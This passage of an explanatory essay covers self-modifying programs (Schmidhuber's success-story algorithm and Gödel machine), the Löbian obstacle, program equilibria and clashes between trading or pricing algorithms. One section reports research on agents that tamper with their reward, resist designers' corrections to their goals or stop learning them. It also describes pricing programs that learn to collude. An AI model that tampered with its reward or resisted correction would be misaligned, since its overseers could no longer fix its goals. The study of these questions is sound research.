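Schmidhuber tested the modules with and without external rewards. An online summary of the 2002 paper, *Exploring the Predictable*, describes the results only in words. Without external rewards, surprises were rare at first, and one module stayed ahead for long periods. Later, the modules often surprised each other, and betting became their main activity.

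With outside rewards, the modules explored first and then collected the rewards they had found. They usually did better than a conventional learner. When the outside rewards were strong, however, the betting system did no better in the long run, or somewhat worse. Curiosity is a plausible reason, since betting takes time away from a task the system already knows how to do. Without figures, it is hard to judge how large either effect was.

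The rules, including the zero-sum payments, also allow a stalemate. A module that usually loses could stop its losses by vetoing every program that leads to a bet, just as a player of matching pennies can avoid losing on average by tossing a fair coin. If both modules did this, exploration would stop. The frequent betting late in the run that had no outside rewards suggests that this did not happen there.

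### Programs that change their own probabilities

The two modules modify themselves by a method that *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) explains in detail for a single learner. The learner's program occupies a row of cells. Each cell has a probability for every value it could hold, and the system draws a value from these probabilities each time it reaches the cell. The paper's example has seven possible instructions: three for arithmetic, one for moving numbers, one for returning to the start, and two for self-modification.

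One of these two, IncProb, picks a cell and a value, raises that value's probability by 15 per cent, and then rescales the cell's probabilities so that they still total 1. If all seven values begin at 1/7, or 14.3 per cent, one use of IncProb raises the chosen value to 16.1 per cent and lowers each of the others to 14.0. Each use multiplies the odds of the chosen value by 1.15, so after about fifty uses that value comes up almost every time. No probability may fall below 0.001, so with six other values the highest possible probability is 0.994.

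IncProb is one of the seven instructions, and the system draws it in the same way as the rest. A program can therefore make IncProb more or less likely, which changes how often and where the program will modify itself later. This changes the procedure of self-modification, the deepest of the three levels, but only in part, because the program cannot alter the 15 per cent step, the reward or the rule that decides which changes to keep.

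### The success-story algorithm

That rule is the success-story algorithm. Before each change, the system saves the old probabilities. It periodically compares the reward per unit of time since its most recent surviving change with the rate since the surviving change before that, or since the start if there was none. If the more recent rate is higher, the change stays for now. Otherwise, the system restores the old probabilities and makes the same comparison for the next most recent change. It treats changes made between two checks as a single block.

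Suppose a learner has earned a total of 50 by time 100. It made one change at time 40, when its total was 10, and another at time 80, when its total was 40.

| Measured from | Reward since then | Time since then | Reward per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Change at time 40 | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Change at time 80 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |

The system undoes the later change because the rate since time 80 is lower than the rate since time 40. It keeps the earlier change because the rate since time 40, 0.67, is higher than the rate since the start, 0.50. The learner earned 0.25 per unit of time before time 40, 0.75 between the two changes, and 0.50 after time 80.

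A surviving change receives credit for everything that happens after it, including the effects of later changes. This matters for a program that learns how to learn, since a change may bring no reward itself but make better changes more likely. The system also counts the time it spends on learning and testing, so a slow method of learning has to bring enough extra reward to make up for the time it takes. The system tests every surviving change again as new rewards come in, so any of them can still be removed.

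The best test of the success-story algorithm compares the same learner with and without it. The learner searched for programs that would lead it to goals in a maze, trying short and likely programs first. After each success, it raised the probabilities of the instructions it had used. The researchers added harder goals in stages. When the learner carried its probabilities from one stage to the next, it needed 873,000 steps with the algorithm and 1.82 million without it. At the end, 63 changes were still in force with the algorithm, compared with 996 without it.

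The rule also protected the learner from a badly chosen learning rate. Schmidhuber and colleagues tried 95 rates from 0.01 to 0.95. With the rule, the learner reached every goal within 100 million steps at all 95 rates. When probabilities were carried over without the rule, only small rates worked. The neuron whose learning rate was too high had a similar problem, but this system could return to an earlier state.

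After the learner found the fifth goal, for example, its probabilities fitted the shortest solution to that goal so closely that the sixth became harder to find. As time passed without enough new reward, the algorithm undid some of the changes, and the search sped up. Schmidhuber's later *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* criticises earlier ways of adapting such searches as prone to this kind of overfitting to tasks already solved.

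The IncProb experiment was more ambitious but is harder to interpret. The learner received three numbers, x, y and z, and had to compute formulas that became harder over time, from x + y to (x + y − z)⁸. After about 100 million attempts, it could compute the last formula almost perfectly. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ attempts, a billion times as many. But the learner worked up through easier formulas, while random search would have had to find the hardest one directly, so the comparison does not show how much of the reduction came from self-modification.

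The learner made about 500,000 changes to itself, of which only about 200 were still in force at the end. It used IncProb much more often soon after the start than near the end, when there was little left to learn. This fits the idea that it was learning when to modify itself, but the researchers admit that it is hard to tell how far that was true.

The learner could also influence when the check took place. The other self-modification instruction, EndSelfMod, switched IncProb off and set how many rewards had to arrive before the next check. A program could therefore postpone its own evaluation, which was useful when a change needed time to pay off. But if a change stopped all reward, it would also delay the check that should undo it, until chance produced enough rewards. In the experiment with the formulas, the researchers fixed the number at five, so the program could not choose it, but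 a change that stopped reward could still delay the check.

### When the opponent is the reason for the gain

The success-story algorithm compares reward before and after a change, so it cannot determine whether the change caused the difference. In a contest, the opponent may have caused it. Suppose the change at time 80 in the earlier example has no effect, but the opponent introduces an error into its own program at the same moment. The learner now earns 20 between times 80 and 100 instead of 10. Its reward rates are 0.60 since the start, 0.83 since time 40 and 1.00 since time 80, so the algorithm keeps the useless change.

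If the opponent then repairs its mistake, the algorithm can correct the error, but only after a delay. Suppose the learner earns 0.5 per unit of time from then on. By time 140 it has earned 80 in total, an average of 0.57 per unit of time since the start, 0.70 since time 40 and 0.67 since time 80. A check then removes the useless change. If the opponent never repairs its mistake, the change can stay indefinitely.

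The opposite error, undoing a useful change, is probably worse. Suppose that in the original example the opponent improved at time 80, and that without its own change the learner would have earned only 6 by time 100. It earned 10, so the change clearly helped. But its rate since time 80 is still lower than its rate since time 40, so the algorithm undoes the change when the learner faces a stronger opponent and most needs it.

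Two opponents can have success stories at the same time without either getting better. In a zero-sum game, for example, player A might be 10 points down at time 40 and make a change. By time 80, A is 10 points up, and player B, now 10 down, makes a change. At time 100, both are back at zero. A has gained 10 points in the 60 time units since its change, and B has gained 10 in the 20 since its own. Both rates are higher than the players' overall average of zero, so both players keep their changes, even though luck alone could have produced these swings.

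Schmidhuber and colleagues describe an experiment with three self-modifying learners, each both predator and prey. A learner gained a point for catching its prey and lost one when its predator caught it. The number of surviving changes tended to grow in all three learners, which the researchers attribute to improving strategies for pursuit and escape. They may well be right, but this growth cannot establish it. A stronger test would set late versions of each learner against saved early versions of the others.

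The evidence is clearer in another experiment, where two learners mostly gained by cooperating. They had to find keys and open doors for each other in a large maze before one of them could reach a goal. The learner that reached it received 5 points and the other received 3. Over 130,000 trials, the average time to reach the goal fell by a factor of 60 (mean of four simulations). Because the maze and the goal stayed the same, the drop reflects real improvement by the pair, though it does not show how much each learner contributed.

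Running the old and new versions of a program against the same frozen opponent would separate the effect of a change from the effect of the opponent. The success-story algorithm does not do this, because it treats the learner's life as a single run that nobody can restart. In the betting system, copying the winner onto the loser gives partial protection. It removes the loser's weakness after one lost bet, which limits how long a useless change can benefit from that weakness.

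Even when the algorithm evaluates a change correctly, it does so only after the system has run with the change and incurred any losses. Schmidhuber designed his later Gödel machine to avoid this by proving that a change would be beneficial before making it.

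## Proving a rewrite beneficial before making it, 2003 to 2016

The Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite worthwhile. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed self-referential mathematical statements in 1931. Nobody has built a practical version, and later work in logic showed that such a program would have trouble approving successors that reason as it does.

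### How the Gödel machine works

The machine divides its time between two programs. A solver interacts with the outside world and can use any learning method, even a poor one. A proof searcher generates candidate replacements for the machine's code and looks for a proof that one of them is worth installing. The proofs start from axioms, which are statements it can use without proving them.

| Subject of the axioms | Example |
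|---|---|
| Hardware | The pointer to the next instruction rises by one at each step unless there is a jump |
| Starting memory | Cells 7 to 9 hold 010 at the start |
| Surroundings | Inputs follow some probability distribution from a known set |
| Rewards and costs | A certain input adds 3 to the total reward |
| Goal | Utility is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life |

The last items on the list are ordinary arithmetic and probability theory. The starting memory includes the machine's own code, so the searcher can reason about itself. A program can contain a routine that prints the whole program, so including the code isn't circular.

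A rewrite runs only when the proof searcher has proved that switching to the new code at a stated time gives higher expected utility than keeping the present code. The new code may replace everything, including the searcher itself, except a few cells reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

The proof only has to show which option is better. Suppose a rewrite takes 1,000 steps to install and cuts a solver routine from 100,000 steps to 50,000. It saves 49,000 steps overall. If the axioms imply that spare time has some value, the searcher can prove that switching is better without calculating the utility of either option.

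Keeping the present code also means continuing to search, so the machine does not take the first improvement it finds. Suppose the present code would earn 10 if it never changed, and candidate A would earn 12 but end the search. If further searching would lead to a candidate that brings the total to 15, even after accounting for the resources used to find it, switching to A is worse than waiting. The statement that the machine must prove before switching to A is therefore false, and the machine should not be able to prove it.

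### What the proof guarantees

Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the goal can be stated formally and that the axioms are consistent. If so, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. He calls such a rewrite globally optimal, but the comparison covers only rewrites this searcher could find with its time and memory.

A valid proof can lead to a harmful rewrite if the axioms, though consistent, describe the machine's environment wrongly. The utility is also an expected value, so a rewrite that helps on average can still turn out badly in the machine's single lifetime.

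The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever improve. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic, if its axioms can be listed mechanically, leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine has to ignore an improvement whose value it cannot prove, or cannot prove in time. Schmidhuber replies that humans face the same limits, which is fair with regard to proof. But people also adopt changes because they worked in trials, and the Gödel machine may do so only if its axioms let it use the trial results to prove that the change is beneficial.

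No practical version of the machine exists, probably mainly because the search for proofs takes too long. The initial searcher tries short proof-writing programs first and gives longer ones less time. With ten possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the total search time. If that program needs one second to write the proof, the search takes around 10²⁰ seconds, or three trillion years. The search still counts as having an optimal order of complexity, because this factor stays the same however hard the problem is. The machine could in principle prove that a faster searcher would be better, but it would have to use the slow searcher to find that proof.

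Schmidhuber left open which useful theorems a designer should supply as extra axioms to shorten the search. Describing the real world in axioms is also difficult. Later self-modifying agents, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, test their rewrites instead of proving them beneficial.

### Löb's theorem

A Gödel machine that replaces its proof searcher has to evaluate code that will itself act on proofs. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out the general argument that the new searcher's changes will be good because it will make only changes it has proved to be good.

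Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. Such a system can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" only if it can also prove S.

The proof uses a sentence L, constructed with Gödel's methods, that means "if the system proves L, then S is true". The proof also assumes that the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".

1. If the system proves L, it can also prove that it has done so, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Combining the two gives a proof of S.
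2. The system can carry out that reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then S is provable".
3. Together with the assumption, this gives "if L is provable, then S is true". That sentence is L, so the system has now proved L.
4. By the first step, it can prove S.

If S is a false statement such as 0 = 1, a consistent system cannot prove it. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore cannot prove "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, proving that conditional would amount to proving that the system never proves 0 = 1. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

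### Why a program cannot simply approve its equal

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents, which in turn approve others, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They called the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for these agents the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose an agent, the parent, acts only when a formal system T proves that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same system. The parent can't list everything the successor will do, since the successor will meet situations that the parent cannot foresee. It therefore needs a general argument:

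1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be safe.

The parent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code, but the argument fails at the second. For any action, T can prove "if T proves this action safe, it is safe" only if T already proves the action safe. The parent would therefore have to approve every possible action in advance, which leaves little reason to have a successor. If T did prove the second line for every action, it would also prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

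This makes some proofs that a rewrite is beneficial hard to obtain, but it does not contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which describes what follows once the machine has found a proof. Even a rewrite that only speeds up the proof searcher is harder to prove beneficial, because making the same future rewrites sooner helps only if those rewrites are good.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is to give each successor a weaker set of axioms than its parent's. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers. A parent that uses Peano arithmetic and also assumes that everything provable in it is true can approve a successor that uses Peano arithmetic alone. That successor cannot approve another like itself. A parent with 100 such layers of assumptions can begin a line of at most 100 successors, each with one layer fewer than the one before.

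Logicians can also construct an endless sequence of systems in which each one proves the next one reliable, but agents built this way may never finish a task. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point. It proves that its successor will press the button, so it doesn't do so itself. Each successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

Another method leaves the number of remaining layers unspecified. An agent accepts an action if it can prove that the action works whenever that number is above some fixed level. Because the number is never set, no agent in the line runs out of layers. A participant in the online discussion *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* points out that the results covered agents that accept a good enough outcome or improve on a fallback plan, but not agents that look for the best plan.

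A designer could also drop the second line of the argument and require only that every successor follow the same rule. The parent can verify this, but it knows only that its successor will have proofs, not that the successor's actions will be safe. The designer has to trust T instead, and no later version may adopt a system better than T.

Finally, an agent could reason with probabilities instead of requiring certainty. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong noted that the obstacle does not apply to such agents, though he did not show that they would approve their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results showing this for agents that maximise expected utility.

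It is less clear whether the obstacle matters in practice. Commenting on the announcement of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, one reader objected that almost all learning is self-modification and questioned why self-modification needed separate treatment. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work took place, accepted in 2016 that practical advanced AI would "almost certainly not be logic-based". He expected such systems to face uncertainty about things they could not deduce, and used logic as a simple setting for studying that problem. The obstacle seems to rule out one design, the agent that requires proof before changing itself. A system that tests its changes instead avoids the obstacle but gives up the guarantee that proof offers.

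### Which agents would change their own goals

A proof that a rewrite raises utility is little use if the rewrite also changes how utility is defined. Schmidhuber answered that the Gödel machine may change its goal only if the change is useful according to its present goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) examined when that answer holds.

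At every step, Everitt and colleagues' agents choose an action in the world and the policy or utility function to use next. They can make any change at any time and know what it will do. The researchers judge performance by the original utility function, which they assume expresses what the designers want.

One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Because of a bug in the interface, one command makes the agent's utility function always return 1. Whether the agent uses this command depends on how it estimates the value of the future.

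Suppose rewards lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay, so an average reward of r per step is worth 10r in total. If the agent keeps its goal, it plays chess well and earns 0.6 per step. If it changes its goal, it no longer tries to win and earns only 0.1 per step under the original utility function, but 1 under the new one. The three kinds of value function compare these options as follows.

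| Value function | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that it assumes will act | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The current one | The new one | 6 | 1 |

A hedonistic agent changes its goal because its future self will be satisfied with anything. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its satisfaction, and may be hard to stop. An ignorant agent is indifferent to the change because it ignores the effect on its later moves. It may damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer. A realistic agent rejects the change because it expects to play worse chess afterwards.

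*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) argued that an agent would not choose to change its utility function, but it assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption and prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it changes to will also act optimally by the original utility function in the situations that actually arise.

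The result depends on the strong assumptions that the agent plans perfectly and knows the effects of every modification, so the difficulty of proving things about a successor does not arise. The theorem also does not rule out other ways of cheating. The chess player will not edit its utility function, but it might edit the chess program to send high rewards for lost games.

Goal preservation causes trouble if the designers made a mistake in the utility function, because a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent that is supposed to learn its goal gradually may prefer to stop learning and keep the goal it has now. It may also stop exploring, because trying uncertain actions usually lowers expected utility.

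### An opponent that also changes

A Gödel machine's axioms have to describe its environment, including any rival. Suppose the machine plays matching pennies as the matcher, against an opponent that has always alternated heads and tails. It can prove that a rewrite exploiting this pattern will win if an axiom states that the opponent will keep alternating. But an opponent that can rewrite itself may stop alternating. The axiom would then be false, and the proof would no longer apply to the game.

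Weaker axioms are safer but justify fewer rewrites. Schmidhuber's design also allows goals based on the worst case instead of the average. With such a goal, the machine could prove that it would do better by flipping a fair coin than by following a fixed rule, assuming only that its rival cannot see the coin. After that switch, the proof searcher would find no more rewrites because none could improve the worst case further.

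Adding the rival's full source code to the axioms doesn't remove the difficulty. If both players were deterministic programs and each could prove in time what the other would play, the matcher would copy the opponent's coin and the opponent would play the reverse of the matcher's. The coins would then have to be both the same and different, so at least one program must fail to predict the other in time. If the rival also acts on proofs, the machine must also establish that what the rival has proved is true, which raises the Löbian obstacle again.

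### Cooperation between programs that read each other

Reading a rival's code is more useful when both players can gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who choose independently and play once should both defect.

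In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), players submit programs that can read each other's code. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

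Tennenholtz extends the idea to any finite game by writing a punishment for deviation into the programs. Equilibria can then produce any payoffs that the players could get by choosing their strategies independently, provided each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could limit it to. This adds no new equilibrium payoffs in matching pennies, because the game is zero-sum and each player can already secure an average of zero.

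Requiring an exact match between source codes is a poor basis for cooperation between programs that rewrite themselves. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding even a comment to one copy makes the other defect against it. A harmless rewrite that made one copy faster would have the same effect.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replace the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Their FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof about the other. Let S be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. Anyone who reads the code can prove that if S is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes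 S true. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The theorem that prevents a parent from approving its successor thus guarantees cooperation here. The results differ because FairBot's own code makes the statement true once a proof of it exists, whereas a proof that an action is safe does not make it safe.

The two FairBots can have different source code, be written in different programming languages and, within limits, use different proof systems. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can get FairBot to cooperate while defecting against it.

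FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it earns 2 points when defecting would earn it 3. A second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It searches for this proof in a stronger system, which adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the stronger system to prove that FairBot would defect, because this requires ruling out a false proof that the defector cooperates, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The table gives the points each program earns against four opponents.

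| Program | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's exact-copy program | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others here, but no program is best against every opponent. For any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. PrudentBot also fails to find a proof against sufficiently slow-moving versions of FairBot, so both defect.

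Real programs cannot search every possible proof. A FairBot that checks all proofs up to a fixed length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough, but the search may be impossibly long. Even with only two symbols, there are about 10³⁰ strings of length 100. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results mean that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-off dilemmas. They cite these computations and the need for a perfectly reliable exchange of code.

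Running the opponent's program may take less computation than proving things about it. But if each program simply simulates the other, the simulations never end. One solution is for a program to cooperate without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise do what its simulated opponent does. If that probability is 5 per cent, the chain stops after about 20 simulations on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that such programs are relatively robust because they respond the same way to opponents that behave the same.

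All these results assume that each player runs the program it disclosed. A program that could rewrite itself after the exchange might show FairBot's code to its rival and then defect. Disclosure would have to cover every rewrite the program could still make, and the rival would need a proof about all of them.

Cooperation between the players can also harm everyone else. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match their competitors' prices. Although the promise looks competitive, it makes charging the monopoly price each seller's best strategy, because each knows that the others would immediately match any price cut.

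## Competing algorithms in markets and in an automated hacking contest, 2010 to 2016

In 2014, the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California, warned of an "algorithm arms race" in *20 Combinatorial Forecasts*, its map of the coming decade. It predicted that people would increasingly design prediction algorithms to "anticipate and outdo one another", and that competition between these programs could create chaos once they controlled markets, cities and social networks. Competing algorithms had already disrupted markets by 2014, but most were simple and none is known to have rewritten itself.

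### Knight Capital and the arms race

A longer IFTF post, *Risks of an algorithm arms race*, gives smart cities, sudden market crashes and the losses of the trading firm Knight Capital as examples. The passage on cities is about hackers attacking the systems that run public infrastructure, and it cites no failure that rival algorithms caused. Market crashes fit the forecast better, but Knight Capital's losses don't fit it at all.

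According to the post, Knight lost over $440 million in less than 30 minutes in 2012 because of a glitch in a high-frequency trading algorithm. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and, in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), reported a loss of over $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading. The faulty program was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

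Knight was replacing a router function that it had stopped using in 2003. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so on 1 August 2012 customers' orders activated the old function on the eighth server. That function was supposed to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades without retesting the function, so the server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

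IFTF compared its arms race to the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. The story fits Knight's router rather well, but the router wasn't competing with another program and would have done the same in a market full of human traders.

### The $23 million book about flies

A purer case of competing programs appeared on Amazon in April 2011, when the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, for more than $1.7 million each. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen worked out the sellers' pricing rules by watching the prices change. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

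Suppose bordeebook starts at $100. Profnath sets its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, or $99.83, and bordeebook responds with 1.270589 times profnath's, or $126.84. Each full cycle raises bordeebook's price by nearly 27 per cent, so the increase in dollars grows every time.

| Cycles completed | Bordeebook's price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | $1,078 |
| 20 | $11,623 |
| 30 | about $125,000 |
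| 40 | about $1.35 million |
| 50 | about $14.6 million |
| 52 | about $23.4 million |

At one cycle a day, the climb from $100 takes a little over seven weeks. The starting price is only an illustration, but the rule can be checked against prices Eisen saw. Early on, he recorded $3,536,675.57 for the more expensive copy. Applying the rule for eight more cycles gives a figure within $50 of the book's highest price, $23,698,655.93, reached on 18 April.

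Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath probably had a copy and wanted to undercut the competition slightly. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, so it needed a margin to cover the cost of buying profnath's copy. But when the two rules interact, prices rise without limit if their factors multiply to more than 1 and fall if they multiply to less than 1. If bordeebook had charged 0.999 times profnath's price, for example, each cycle would have lowered the price by about 0.27 per cent.

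Each program read one number and multiplied it by another, with no upper limit on the result. Neither predicted anything. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath eventually noticed and lowered its price. On 19 April it was asking $106.23, and bordeebook followed at $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. The prices were highly unstable, but they followed such a regular pattern that Eisen and his friends could predict the next one to five digits. They soon began to wonder how someone might exploit that.

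### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes it at length and adds an analysis of every trade in the E-mini market, where the crash began, according to the regulators. E-minis are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

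Traders were already nervous that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Mother Jones, in *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010), identified the company as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. Its selling program was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

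That rule treats high volume as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program tries to sell 900 in the next. If other traders then start passing the same contracts back and forth and volume reaches 30,000, it tries to sell 2,700, even though there are no new buyers.

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and rarely hold much for long, were among the early buyers. They soon began selling to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official figures for the worst 14 seconds, in which these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, 49 per cent of all E-mini trading at the time, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Over roughly the same seconds, the price fell another 1.7 per cent. Orders to buy had fallen from $6 billion at the start of the day to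 $58 million.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to rise. But the disruption had already reached individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40. By 3:08, most prices were roughly back to normal.

### Who caused it

According to the official report, the large sale triggered the crash and did so much damage because of how the programs interacted. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". The market data firm Nanex objected that the selling program had never placed orders that would execute immediately, which would make it a less likely trigger. Other researchers later found that about half of its orders were meant to execute immediately. Another study found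 signs of unusually one-sided trading hours before the crash. In 2015, American authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and alleged that these orders had also contributed to the crash.

Kirilenko and colleagues changed their emphasis between versions of their paper on the 2010 Flash Crash. In a 2011 draft, they concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In the 2014 version, they wrote that these traders "did not cause" the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The published paper's main finding is that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell.

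The researchers picked out traders who bought and sold throughout the day without building up large positions, and labelled the 16 most active accounts high-frequency traders. They then measured how the holdings of traders in this group moved with prices from second to second. For the high-frequency traders, the relationship was statistically the same during the crash as over the previous three days, but it changed for the slower traders.

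The holdings also show that the fast traders could absorb little of the fund's selling. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower traders never held more than 1,500, while the fund was trying to sell 75,000. Shortly before the pause, as prices fell further, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier.

These findings are easier to reconcile than the changes in wording suggest. A program can follow its usual rule and still make a crash worse if the rule is to sell contracts quickly and everyone else is selling. Because prices and holdings influence each other, the researchers avoid causal claims about that relationship, and the paper cannot show how far prices would have fallen without the fast traders. But its findings do weaken the idea that the programs malfunctioned or began trading by new rules that afternoon.

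### Price jumps too fast for people

The flash crash lasted long enough for people to watch it. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) looked for much shorter events in American share prices from 2006 to 2011. They counted a crash when a price fell at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within 1.5 seconds, and counted upward spikes in the same way. They found 18,520 such events, more than ten per trading day. The events became much more common at durations below about a second, roughly the time a person needs to notice a problem and react.

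Johnson and colleagues interpret this as a change from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone, in which many similar programs crowd into the same few strategies. The events were too fast for people to react during them, but this does not show that the programs were reacting to one another. A single large order can use up all the nearby offers and move the price just as quickly. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame many of these events on such orders, together with the rules for trading across several exchanges.

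More dramatic claims come from interviews. In The Guardian's *Franken-algorithms* (2018), the historian George Dyson says that some trading firms let programs try out rules with small amounts of money and reinforce the ones that worked. In the same article, Johnson describes a new kind of algorithm that can "rewrite bits of its own code", and thinks he has seen evidence of it on Facebook. Neither gives an example that others could examine. Trading firms keep their programs secret, so self-modifying ones may well exist. But fixed rules were enough to produce the events described here. The Amazon sellers' rules, Knight's router and the fund's selling program were all fixed, and nothing in the official account of the flash crash suggests that any program involved rewrote itself.

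### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Pricing programs that learn can also become too stable. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the prices both sellers had charged in the previous period. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried a random one, less often as time went on. After each period, it adjusted the estimate for the price it had just used. The programs could not communicate, and they started with no information about how demand worked or the possibility of cooperation.

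The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. On a scale where 0 is the profit under normal competition and 100 is the profit of a monopoly, pairs of programs typically scored between 70 and 90.

High prices alone might mean that the programs had learned badly. To check, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next several periods both returned to the old level. The brief price war made undercutting unprofitable. This punishment was emergent behaviour, since nobody had written it into the programs, but it required the memory of the last prices that the designers had given each program.

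It is less clear how much this matters outside a simulation. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and a shop that changed its prices once a day would take more than a thousand years to go through half a million periods. Firms could train their programs in simulation first, but they would have to guess what their rivals' programs would do. The effect was also weaker with three or four sellers, but it did not disappear.

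Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose when both appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms, but not when only one had. That is what one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other. However, the researchers could not inspect the programs, and had to infer which stations used them from changes in how the stations set prices.

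Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) extended the question to financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their simulated traders had some information about an asset's value and learned how heavily to trade on it. Heavy trading moves the price towards the true value and uses up the profit, so all the traders gain if each holds back. The traders learned to hold back without communicating.

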